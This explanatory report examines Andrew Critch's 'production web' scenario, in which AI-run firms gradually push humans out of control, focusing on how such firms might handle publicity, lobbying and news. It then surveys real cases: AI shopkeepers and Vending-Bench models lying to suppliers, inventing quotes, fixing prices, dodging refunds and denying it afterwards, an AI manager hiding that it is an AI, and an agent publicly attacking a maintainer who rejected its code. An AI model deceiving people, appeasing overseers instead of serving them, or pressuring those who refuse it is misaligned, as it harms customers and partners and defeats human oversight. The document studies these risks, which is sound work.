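# Automated publicity, lobbying and news in the production web scenario

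## The production web story and how humans lose control in it

The production web is a hypothetical network of automated companies that supply one another and can keep running without human input. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked on AI risk at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, introduced the idea on 31 March 2021 in a LessWrong post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story is fictional and has several versions. In all of them, software takes over running companies, the companies make people better off for a while, and humanity still dies out, with no single culprit.

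Two years later, Critch retold the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the risks that AI poses to whole societies. Critch and Russell (2023) observed that most earlier research had dealt with one advanced system whose goals go wrong. The production web is an attempt to picture a disaster without such a system. Its central event is a loss of control, the point after which humans can no longer stop or redirect the automated economy without unbearable losses.

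### Version 1a, step by step

Version 1a begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyses a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff and even settle conflicts, so they automate most of their own jobs.

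Competition then spreads the software through nearly every industry, where it replaces managers at several levels and sometimes the chief executive. The result is the AI-run firm, a company in which software makes the management decisions, even if humans still own it or sit on its board. Companies that keep human decision-makers fall behind, so everyone is under pressure to automate, including those who dislike the idea. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers that retells the story for newcomers, gives the example of a chief executive who insists on human approval for major decisions. Her competitors close deals in minutes while her company takes hours, and her shareholders revolt over the poor returns.

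In Critch's story, firms close to full automation negotiate faster, handle more deals at once and come up with more inventive terms. Over time they increasingly trade with each other. This small economy forms among companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company whose robots can build almost anything, given raw materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these industries meet each other's needs, so the group can carry on without the rest of the economy.

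Humans can be shut out without anyone deciding to exclude them. In the version of the story in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, an automated steelmaker asks hundreds of suppliers for quotes at once. Most have sales staff who need hours or days to check stock and consult a manager, while a few have systems that answer in seconds. Because delay costs money, the steelmaker is buying only from the fast suppliers within months.

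Meanwhile, one company in the web produces an "engineer assistant" that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of the web's companies. In Critch's story, the workers leave with very generous retirement packages and the web sells abundant goods and services at very low prices, so people have little reason to object.

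Loosely speaking, each company maximises production in its own industry, but its actual objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters, the numbers inside an AI model that training adjusts. That training took place early in the software boom and aimed to find productive ways of doing business. As a result, there is no written goal that a board could read and reject.

Human institutions also fail to keep up with the production web. Its companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, so governments lack the paper trail they would need for an audit. Board members, "concerned and overwhelmed", cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts do not help either, because they judge competition cases by the consumer welfare standard, roughly whether customers end up worse off, and customers who can buy cheap goods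 do not appear to be.

Eventually everyone realises that the companies' objectives are at odds with human survival. By then nobody can stop the companies, because their facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to people's basic needs. Humans lost control earlier, at a date the characters could not have named. From then on the companies have no need to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Machines have little need for farmland, drinking water or atmospheric oxygen, and the web gradually depletes or destroys these resources until humans can no longer survive. In version 1a, people die as a side effect of the companies' activity, not from an attack.

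The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined a closed loop of trade in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), where algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that make goods for other algorithm-run companies. Critch names this "ascended economy" as earlier thinking along the same lines. Alexander doubted that such a loop would come about. He pictured one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel, each buying from the other forever, whether or not anybody else wants either product. But he argued that the earliest companies exist to sell to people, later ones exist to sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. He thought one would form only by accident, perhaps through small mismatches that add up along a very long chain of suppliers.

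Version 1a has a mechanism that Alexander lacked. Firms prefer fast trading partners, so they can end up trading in a closed loop that nobody intended. This does not answer his other point, that the chain of ownership ends in human shareholders. If each company's software faithfully served its owners, they could tell it not to use up their oxygen. Critch's story therefore requires the companies' objectives to drift away from what their owners want. This looks like the weakest step in the plot, because version 1a contains almost nothing on how it happens beyond the remark about opaque parameters.

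### Processes that run whoever carries them out

In a "multipolar" AI scenario, many powerful AI systems or AI-equipped actors shape events, while in a "unipolar" one a single system or actor dominates. The production web is multipolar, so there is no central machine to switch off. But Critch cares less about the number of actors than about what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), which keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps.

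Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front choose the route and the people at the back follow, but the process is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives even if who is at the front changes a good deal during the walk. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk that friend out of it. He suspects the same of some routes to extinction, where fixing or shutting down one AI system or one company would not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure in which they all operate.

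Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, explains it through roles such as producer and consumer. To understand why a market ends in disaster, he would ask whether it has monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether regulatory capture is likely, meaning that regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public. The answers would explain more than the actions of particular firms.

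Critch illustrates the point by rewriting his own story. In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In 1c, banks automate and keep up. In 1d, the same events happen at high speed, with organisations run by software. Humans die out in every version, but Critch wrote the endings, so the versions are not evidence that he is right.

Critch thinks robust processes probably have a control loop behind them. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off when the reading strays from the setting. Competition acts on companies in a similar way. A firm that keeps slow human managers loses business to faster rivals until it automates or closes, and either outcome puts the economy back on course towards faster production. This is why Critch thinks one can predict the replacement of humans without knowing which jobs will go first, or whether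 the old banks will automate or give way to new ones. The process is a regularity in how firms respond to one another, and he warns against treating it as a person with wishes.

The prediction depends on how tightly the competitive loop constrains companies. One reader ranked Critch's post among the most important ever written on AI catastrophe but thought its stories assume too readily that the economy makes the most efficient change available. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a company. Rules can also change the outcome. Drug companies compete hard and rush to reach the market, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes this to strict approval before sale, heavy liability, and doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a proven record. It finds few such safeguards around AI so far. The example fits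 Critch's view that some RAAPs are good, and he endorses a proposal for competing suppliers of regulation as a process that could protect society.

### Who or what is to blame

Critch offers two accounts of what destroys humanity in version 1a. In the agent-focused account, the cause is the combined behaviour of many agents, each of which plays a significant role and none of which is primarily responsible. In the agent-agnostic account, the cause is competitive pressure to increase production, which leads to processes that gradually exclude humans from control of the world and then from existence. He regards these accounts as compatible, in the way that chemistry and biology both describe the human body.

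The agent-focused and process-focused views suggest different remedies. Someone thinking about agents will want all of them to have a strong preference against marginalising humans. Someone thinking about the process will want to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and make dealings between firms more cooperative. Critch wants both, but concedes that it is unclear what level of pressure would be tolerable in any given industry.

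In their retelling, Critch and Russell classify societal-scale harms from AI with a series of yes-or-no questions. They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. Only if there is one, they then ask whether it expected a major impact, foresaw a risk, meant harm and was a state. The production web has no such group, because many competing companies build the management software and almost every other company adopts it, so it falls under Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". Their real-world example of this type is the flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms from various companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Humans were able to reverse the damage afterwards, but Critch and Russell warn that this might not always be possible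 with more powerful and widespread AI.

They condense the production web into four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is still helping the people who use it.
2. Humans hand over control bit by bit, because competition pushes institutions to (a) work faster by automating internally and (b) close deals faster by favouring partners that are also fully automated.
3. Humans fail to agree on when, and how far, to slow the technology down or shut it off.
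4. Once the loop has closed, neither making nor selling goods gives the companies a reason to protect people, and in time they do harm.

This version stops just short of certain extinction. Humanity has to decide when and how to stop the web by physical means. At best, a shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, there is armed conflict with the companies, or humans perish before they can organise a defence. Critch and Russell use two comparisons to make human dependence on the web plausible. Some ants feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and end up guarding the trees. Humans built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies in many places interfere.

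In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimates a 50% chance that humanity survives the arrival of artificial general intelligence but then gradually cedes control of the Earth to it and dies out through "industrial dehumanization". He places 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. He adds a separate 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first such systems. He expects industrial dehumanization to end in extinction because he thinks between 1% and 10% of humans will willingly tolerate it and gain power from it, until AI systems replace them too. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, many of whom told him that humanity probably does not deserve to survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) quotes both his estimate and the four-step summary, and extends the argument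 from companies to culture and the state.

Neither the four steps nor version 1a mentions a press office, a lobbyist or a newspaper. Yet step 3 is a political failure. To agree on a slowdown, people would have to know what the companies were doing, come to see it as dangerous, and persuade legislators to act against firms that were making everyone richer. Critch's remedy in the 2024 post is also political. He wants industries that serve humans, such as healthcare, to secure a lasting hold over regulation on humanity's behalf. AI-run firms could try to secure the same hold. They would face the overseers, meaning the boards, auditors, regulators, legislators and courts whose job is to supervise companies, and the voters behind them. Where do publicity, lobbying and news fit in this chain, and would humans lose control without them?

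## What each version says about publicity, lobbying and news

In 2021 Critch published four versions of the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch and Russell retold the story in 2023, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* retold it in 2025. A detail about publicity, lobbying or news in one of these six versions usually does not hold in the others.

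The companies in version 1d are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run on software and automatic contracts and have no conventional management. In the comparison of the six versions below, "lobbying" means any attempt to influence the people who write or enforce rules, or the voters behind them.

| Version | Firms' own messaging | Lobbying | News production | Why overseers fail |
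|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, management first (2021) | None | None | None | Digital currencies leave no paper trail; boards cannot tell service from appeasement; courts see cheap goods and no harm |
| 1b, engineering first (2021) | None, apart from software that negotiates deals | None | None | As in 1a |
| 1c, banks adapt (2021) | Regulators demand reports on how firms will benefit society | None by firms; countries compete to attract them | None | Strict countries fall behind; a shutdown would mean civil war |
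| 1d, DAOs (2021) | Free housing, which other DAOs subsidise for the sake of their image | Gifts to homeowners; a disarmament deal with heads of state, some of them under threat | Anonymous news sites; later, articles selected to favour DAOs | Everything happens within months; few people notice at first; DAOs appear beneficial |
| Critch and Russell (2023) | Software's decisions bring good PR; firms learn to want "social status" | None in the story itself | None | Auditors find no legible records; change is too gradual to provoke action |
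| *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) | Human-oversight policies that survive only for show | Firms announce plans to relocate | None | Countries fear losing the automated economy; officials depend on AI to handle information |

### The slow versions of 2021

In version 1b, where engineers lose their jobs first, the new algorithm turns an engineer's plain-language instructions into code, and engineers soon let the software run their projects. It replaces engineers at various levels, sometimes including the chief technology officer. Firms still have to make deals with customers and with each other, so some use the coding software to build automated negotiators. Later, one company in the web produces a "manager assistant" that decides what to build next and passes instructions to the coding software. The story then continues as in 1a, and governments fail to regulate the companies for the same reasons.

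The negotiators are the only tool in 1b for dealing with outsiders, and their work is commercial. Critch gives no company in 1a or 1b a spokesman, a lobbyist or a newspaper. The closest he comes is the board members' worry that the companies may only be appeasing humanity, which suggests that somebody or something is managing people's impressions. But in these versions the companies keep people content by selling goods very cheaply and giving departing workers generous packages, neither of which requires publicity.

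Regulators resist more in 1c. Some banks automate and keep the companies as customers, so the companies do not switch to digital currencies as they do in 1a. Regulators still struggle to understand how the companies produce so much so cheaply, so they demand more regular and detailed reports from the companies and their banks. They want to know what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society.

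That last demand is close to a request for publicity. Unlike a spending record, which an auditor can check against a bank's ledger, a statement about benefits to society is an argument, and in an AI-run firm software would presumably write it. Critch does not say whether the companies comply or whether their reports are honest. In his scenario, countries that relax their rules to attract production web companies see their GDP and export revenues boom, and their citizens enjoy more goods and services. Stricter countries either loosen their own rules or become less significant.

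No company in 1c asks a government for anything. The companies do more business where the rules are lighter, and governments conclude for themselves that lighter rules bring business. This need not be regulatory capture, since citizens are benefiting from the boom and officials may be representing them faithfully. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down and return to a more human-centred economy. Governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so they do not shut it down.

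Critch included this variant to show that it does not matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do. On this view, a propaganda campaign could replace the contest between countries without changing the ending. That may be why the slow versions contain no propaganda, and it is a reason not to read much into the omission, since Critch needed only a few examples of how overseers could fail.

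### Version 1d, the "flash economy"

Version 1d shows the same process at high speed. On day 1 a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin. More transactions would raise the currency's value, so CoinMart also releases open-source software that bargains in ordinary language. Developers use it to build DAOs, which search the web for profitable business relationships and email the people involved. The DAOs take a cut in GasCoin through "smart contracts", agreements that software carries out automatically. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

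Within their first week, most DAOs work out that better bargaining methods would earn them more GasCoin, so they make deals with human companies for computing power and start experimenting. By day 90, many of them can model human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably and can infer private information from clues. One DAO then sets up a series of anonymous news sites where it strategically releases its discoveries, and readers do not learn that a DAO runs them.

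Between days 90 and 100, some of these sites begin to leak true information about existing companies. The leaks subtly change the companies' strategic positions and make them more willing to do business with DAOs. Critch gives no example, but a site might reveal that a manufacturer's main supplier is close to bankruptcy. The manufacturer would then need a new supplier quickly, and a DAO could email an offer to arrange one. By day 150 DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. Between days 120 and 180, other DAOs copy the method with their own anonymous news sites and are similarly successful in all the major industries.

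At this stage, news is a bargaining tool aimed at companies. Its use spreads in the same way as the management software in 1a. One DAO gains an advantage and the others imitate it, so nobody has to plan a takeover of the press. Because the leaks are true, fact-checking them would not reveal who chose to publish them or what the publisher hoped to gain.

Only government agencies with surveillance powers and executives who talk regularly to other executives notice how much of the economy now passes through DAOs. Before anyone can organise opposition, several DAOs have made deals with mining and construction companies to extract raw materials and build large, well-defended facilities. They build the machines through manufacturing and robotics companies, mostly to designs that their own research programmes produced between days 90 and 120. All this construction begins within the first six months.

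During months 6 to 12, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies. It starts building free solar-powered homes and robot-run farms to feed people. The project first hires about 100,000 carpenters, which Critch puts at almost 10% of the world's total. With help from robots, each team of ten finishes a house in six hours, and the project builds 10,000 free houses a day. As robots replace the carpenters, who receive generous severance, the rate climbs to 100,000 a day by the end of the year.

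House prices fall, which gives existing homeowners a reason to complain. Many of them receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses, which Critch says are meant to deter regulatory opposition. Other DAOs subsidise the housing project because they benefit when the public thinks better of DAOs. No other version has automated firms spending money on their image.

The gifts are an unusual kind of lobbying because they go to voters with a grievance, who may then never take it to a legislature. Nobody in 1d drafts a bill, pays for an election campaign or offers a regulator a job.

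Almost everyone in the world now sees articles that DAOs have strategically selected to reinforce a positive view of the DAO economy, and the general feeling is that humanity has "won the lottery" with technology. Some religious leaders call the DAOs a miracle, which makes it harder to organise opposition. Some officials and regulators do become worried, but the DAOs appear to be doing good, unlike a pandemic, which is plainly harmful, so governments respond slowly and with little coordination.

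Critch does not explain how the DAOs get from running anonymous websites to choosing what nearly everybody reads, which is a large step. They might buy up publishers, influence the software that recommends articles, or run enough popular sites. Executives will read a site that exposes their competitors' secrets, but most people have no comparable reason to abandon their usual newspapers and feeds. Critch also does not separate the effect of the favourable coverage from that of the free houses. People with a new home and free food might well think they had won the lottery without any help from the news.

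At the start of the second year, a news site reports that all the nuclear-armed countries have agreed to give up their weapons under a settlement that a DAO negotiated with their leaders. Lethal autonomous drones have visited some of the leaders to encourage their compliance. The public celebrates. Critch does not say who runs the site or whether its readers hear about the drones. The negotiation is the only time in 1d that a DAO deals directly with heads of state.

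Three DAOs, including the one that builds houses, then begin covering the Earth with factories that make more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and builds five more every day until its resources run out. To avoid fighting, the three DAOs divide the planet and the space above it into sectors, which they fortify. The ending is the same as in 1a.

The leaks to executives come early and help DAOs get into nearly every major company. Critch places the favourable coverage for the general public later, in months 6 to 12, when construction of the defended facilities has already begun, so the coverage could not have helped start it.

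### Reputation in the 2023 retelling

Critch and Russell label their production web "Story 1b", but its plot follows Critch's version 1a, in which managers lose their jobs first. They leave out the news sites, the DAOs and the contest between lenient and strict countries, and they add an interest in reputation.

In the 2021 version, the management software recommends more profitable decisions. In the 2023 version, it recommends profitable decisions that "also yield positive PR and networking opportunities for managers". The phrase could mean good publicity for the company or for the managers personally, but the networking plainly benefits the managers. The software makes managers look good before it ends up doing their jobs, which helps explain why they would welcome it. However, the publicity is a by-product of ordinary business decisions, and Critch and Russell do not describe the software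 writing press releases or talking to journalists.

The companies' goals also differ between the 2021 and 2023 versions. The 2021 companies can loosely be described as maximising production. The 2023 companies pursue a vague mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating the decisions of human business leaders. A firm that wants status always has a reason to look after its reputation, whereas a firm that cares only about production will do so when a bad reputation threatens output, for instance because a regulator might close a factory.

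AI-run firms might also take up publicity and lobbying through imitation, without any instruction to do so. Human executives court journalists, give to universities and sit on government advisory panels, so software that learned from them might well pick up the same habits. Critch and Russell do not draw this conclusion, and social status plays no further part in their plot.

In Critch and Russell's account, trade stops giving the companies a reason to protect people once the loop has closed. But a company that wanted people's admiration would still have some reason not to ruin their drinking water, so the story works only if that motive fades. Perhaps the companies come to care only about their standing with each other, as firms that trade mainly with other automated firms might, or perhaps they find it cheaper to appear admirable than to be so. Critch and Russell do not adopt either explanation.

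Elsewhere in their paper they do describe a mechanism for the latter. A system trained entirely on user feedback may learn to trick users into thinking it is more helpful than it is. They discuss this under a different type of risk, where an AI product that its makers expected to do good turns out to be harmful, and do not apply it to the production web. It would apply fairly naturally to a company whose software had learned to value good publicity.

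Lobbying comes up only before the story, in a comparison with oil companies. Critch and Russell add that tobacco companies behaved similarly for many years, and warn that an unchecked AI industry could do the same much faster. Yet no company in their story interferes with a regulator. Leaders in "more conservative jurisdictions" struggle to understand how the companies make so many products so cheaply, and auditors learn little because the companies have no records that a human can easily read. People find it hard to act together because the world changes so gradually, and the change eventually becomes irreversible.

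Their proposed remedies match that plot. They call for regulating algorithms much as food and drugs are regulated, for institutions that oversee the behaviour of algorithms worldwide, and for a new technical discipline to support both. These would all help regulators who lack information, but none addresses companies that try to influence the regulators themselves, which is the problem the oil and tobacco examples raise.

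### Relocation and safety washing in the 2025 retelling

Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of the AI Safety Atlas textbook, adapts the production web in an appendix. In this version, companies automate one department at a time: first procurement, then scheduling, logistics and customer service, and finally management. Rules require the AI systems to write out their reasoning, so humans can technically read it, but they increasingly struggle to understand the data behind it.

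Grey and Segerie's version includes "safety washing", a term modelled on greenwashing, in which a company publicises its safety commitments while cutting corners on testing. In the story, some companies adopt well-intentioned policies that keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person oversees the automated decisions. When the policies threaten competitiveness, they quietly turn into "safety washed metrics", and the companies can still point to human oversight after it has lost its substance. Grey and Segerie do not say whether executives or software are responsible, though the executives have a motive, since shareholders are punishing anyone who slows down.

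The conflict with governments is more direct than in Critch's versions. After noticing that automated companies control most manufacturing, several governments pass laws requiring human oversight of major business decisions. The AI systems in charge conclude that this would slow the companies down, so they announce plans to move them to countries with friendlier rules or turn them into DAOs, which have no specific legal home. Other countries immediately offer tax incentives, because such companies bring in huge revenues and need no schools or hospitals. Countries whose automated firms deal in raw materials try harder to regulate. Automated industries then stop trading with them or leave, and voters blame the politicians for unemployment and lost tax revenue.

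In 1d, Critch's DAOs are new organisations that start as brokers and work their way into the economy. In the 2025 version, DAO status is instead a legal escape route for companies that already dominate the economy. These companies don't need secret news sites, because their threat to leave works best when it is public.

The threat does not always work. In the same story, several governments have introduced high taxes and wealth redistribution, which is hard to reconcile with countries outbidding each other on tax breaks. Grey and Segerie use the redistribution to explain why people do not revolt, and also mention cheaper houses, more plentiful food and AI systems that create personalised entertainment people love. Governments sign international agreements to limit automation, but these fail because any country that cheats gains a decisive advantage.

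Instead of news, this version describes a dependence on AI for information. By the end, officials could not manage most legal and political systems without AI systems, which gather and present the information they use. A company that controlled one of these AI systems could influence a minister more effectively than any newspaper could. No company does this in Grey and Segerie's version, and they mention the dependence only to explain why nobody can switch off the automated economy.

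### A composite picture

Only the fast version, 1d, contains firm-run news. The idea of AI-run firms that handle their own publicity, lobby regulators and produce the news combines that version with the interest in reputation from 2023 and the pressure on governments from 2025. Nobody in any of the six versions lobbies in the everyday sense of asking legislators to change the law. Machine-learning-enhanced lobbyists appear in a separate scenario, a story that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a week after Critch's post.

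The borrowed parts are hard to combine. The DAOs in 1d profit by concealing that they run the news, whereas a company that wants social status needs people to know whom to admire. A DAO in 1d also has to keep its ownership of a news site secret for only a few months. In the slow versions, where automation spreads over years, a company would have to do so for much longer, while human reporters were still at work.

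Critch's theory still offers some support for combining the versions. If competition rewards whatever wins business, and secretly owned news sites win business, then slower firms should adopt them too, as the other DAOs do from day 120. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the sites would still win business in a slower world, where people had time to find out who owned them.

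## Public relations run by AI

Companies have long paid people to track what customers, journalists and officials think of them and to respond when opinion turns. In an AI-run firm, software could take over this work along with purchasing and scheduling. Critch does not describe how that would happen, but the elements of such a process already exist in ordinary firms and in the way developers train software.

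### How reputation becomes a goal

The software would start with information that firms already collect: sales figures, reporters' questions, the tone of reviews and social media posts, and the reactions of overseers, such as an inspector's letter or a board member's worried question. It would respond with press statements, answers to complaints and gestures of goodwill such as a refund or a donation to a school. Then it would check the same information again. If sales had recovered and the inspector had stopped writing, the software would be more likely to respond the same way next time.

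Software that pursues profit will protect the firm's image without being told to, as long as doing so is profitable. Training can also instill this goal directly. If developers reward the software for high customer ratings, it will learn to do whatever raises ratings, and it may keep pursuing them when they no longer bring in money. Critch and Russell's firms, which learn to seek social status by imitating executives, would acquire a similar goal.

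Suppose a factory's waste seeps into a town's wells. Cleaning the wells would cost $2 million and end 90% of the complaints. A prompt apology, free bottled water and a new sports hall would cost $200,000 and end 85% of them. Software that has learned from hundreds of such disputes to reduce complaints cheaply will choose the second option, leaving the town content but its wells still dirty. This can happen even if every statement the software issues is true, no manager has ordered a cover-up, and the software has no plan to mislead anyone.

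In Critch's scenario, board members cannot tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". A company serves people by doing what is good for them, even if they would never notice, and appeases them by doing whatever stops them from objecting. Usually both lead to the same behaviour, because people can judge a product like a cheap fridge for themselves, and the easiest way to please them is to sell a good one. The behaviour differs when people cannot see a harm or will not feel it for years, and boards have the least information about those cases.

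More data on satisfaction, complaints and press coverage would not help board members, because the software has learned to improve those measures and they would look good whether or not anything was wrong. Board members could ask the software what it is doing, but the answer would come from the same system that writes the press statements. Critch also expects boards to give up regular check-ins with the software, because meetings slow a company down and its competitors are not holding them.

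An outsider could still test the wells without warning the company. Without such tests, the difference would show only when the company no longer needed anyone's approval. The companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* reach that point once nobody can shut them down, and they stop appeasing humans.

Appeasement can be harmless. A baker who cares only about money will still bake good bread if customers can go elsewhere, and much of ordinary commerce works this way. In Critch's story, appeasement becomes a problem when people can no longer withdraw their business or permission.

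### How much corporate text AI already writes

Companies have already handed over a good deal of the drafting to AI. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated the share of sentences across a whole collection of releases that a language model had written or substantially changed, but did not try to decide whether AI had written any particular release.

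The method was tested on human texts from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, mixed with AI-generated texts in known proportions. For press releases, the estimates were within 3.3 percentage points of the true AI-generated share and usually two or three points too high.

AI use rose sharply three or four months after the launch. On the distribution service Newswire, the estimated share reached 24.3% in December 2023 and was still 23.8% in September 2024. On PRNewswire, which generally serves larger corporations, it reached 16.4% and then stayed level. Science and technology releases had a slightly higher share than other kinds.

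The plateau is hard to interpret. Perhaps every company that wanted to use AI was already doing so by the end of 2023. But the method misses AI text that people have heavily edited and text from models that imitate human writing well, so use may have kept growing undetected. Liang and colleagues suggest reading their figures as a lower bound. Their data also end before Anthropic first put a model in charge of a shop, and are weak evidence of companies' habits in 2026.

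The same study estimated that by August 2024, AI had written 17.7% of the text in consumer complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency that oversees financial companies. A bank's AI-drafted reply may therefore answer an AI-drafted complaint. This complicates the feedback loop, because software that gauges people's anger from their complaints may be measuring another model's writing style.

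Liang and colleagues suggest that AI drafting could suit companies that want to hide sensitive information behind generic language, though they did not test this. Their figures also don't show who decided to publish. A press officer who asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph still manages the firm's image. Better evidence on software that makes such decisions comes from a few experiments in which a model runs a business.

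### What AI shopkeepers have told people

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company, working with the AI safety evaluation firm Andon Labs, let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic told the model, nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

In the first phase, Claudius quoted low prices and over-optimistic delivery times, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, made Claudius check costs and delivery times before answering, and added a second AI, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive. Results improved, though it is unclear whether Seymour was the reason. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests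 for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to run the shop like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, this is a small real example of approval becoming an objective. The models were instructed to make a profit, but their tendency to please came from earlier training that had nothing to do with shops. This tendency made Claudius easy to persuade. While staff were voting on a name for the AI chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had backed "Big Dawg", and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested it. Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job.

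Models that bargained harder made different statements. Andon Labs runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes adversarial suppliers, and each model's score is an average over five runs. In the Arena, a competitive version, several models sell from the same location.

Claude Opus 4.6 did very well in the simulation early in 2026. According to the website Claude World, it told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought from nobody else, and won a 40% price cut. In fact it had ordered from other suppliers, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success in its end-of-year review, and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* also describes it avoiding refunds and coordinating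 prices. It steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and, as Futurism reported, denied this several simulated months later.

Not all later models behaved this way. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had lied about paying refunds, whereas Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. It also performed worse, though honesty may not be the reason. At its highest effort setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as its predecessor and had to compress its memory more than twice as often.

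The deception returned in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 invented a cheaper quote from a competing distributor to pressure a supplier. In the company's other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In July, Claude Opus 5 also invented supplier quotes and broke 11 truces with rival sellers, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In the Arena, it paid customers just $8.54 in refunds. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reported that it made a record profit of $11,182.

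Most of these lies were about things the listener could not easily check. A supplier cannot see a rival's quote, and a customer promised a refund finds out only when the money does not arrive. In Critch's story, too, appeasing people differs from serving them when they cannot easily check what they are told. But the models had identified the setting as a simulation, so they may have lied as they would in a game. Andon Labs' co-founder nevertheless concluded that even the most advanced models cannot yet run real businesses without human supervision.

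Andon Labs has also put models in charge of real businesses. By August 2025, it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop where an AI agent named Luna hires staff, manages stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers.

Luna's openness about being an AI depended on the audience. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that in job interviews it did not volunteer the fact and admitted it only when pressed, for example when candidates asked it to turn on its camera. It was no more open with suppliers. But the press release to local media announced that an AI ran the shop, which was the reason anyone would cover it. A feedback loop would produce this pattern of disclosing the fact where it attracted attention and withholding it where it might put someone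 off. However, humans at Andon Labs may have contributed to the release, so the pattern may not be Luna's doing.

Luna also answers press queries. In *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Sherwood News asked it about union busting and whether an AI deserves pay. In a comment to USA Today, quoted by Moneywise, Luna described AI as "a tool that empowers people" by leaving humans free for creative decisions. Moneywise points out that Luna itself had chosen the shop's music, designed its logo and coordinated the painting of its mural. Andon Market's website advertises "the most human kind of store" in text signed "Luna, Owner".

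This is fairly ordinary marketing, and a human press officer might have written all of it. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the more serious allegations that Luna lied about what it had done in the store and monitored employees. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence on the details.

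Workers sometimes reveal things that a firm would prefer its customers not to know. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's stranger purchases, according to a passage from Andon Labs that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. In the production web, all the workers have left with generous retirement packages, so firms no longer face this source of bad publicity.

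### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The closest real case to software that puts public pressure on someone who can refuse it comes from open-source programming. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside as practice for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and told him to "judge the code, not the coder", as Willison noted the next day.

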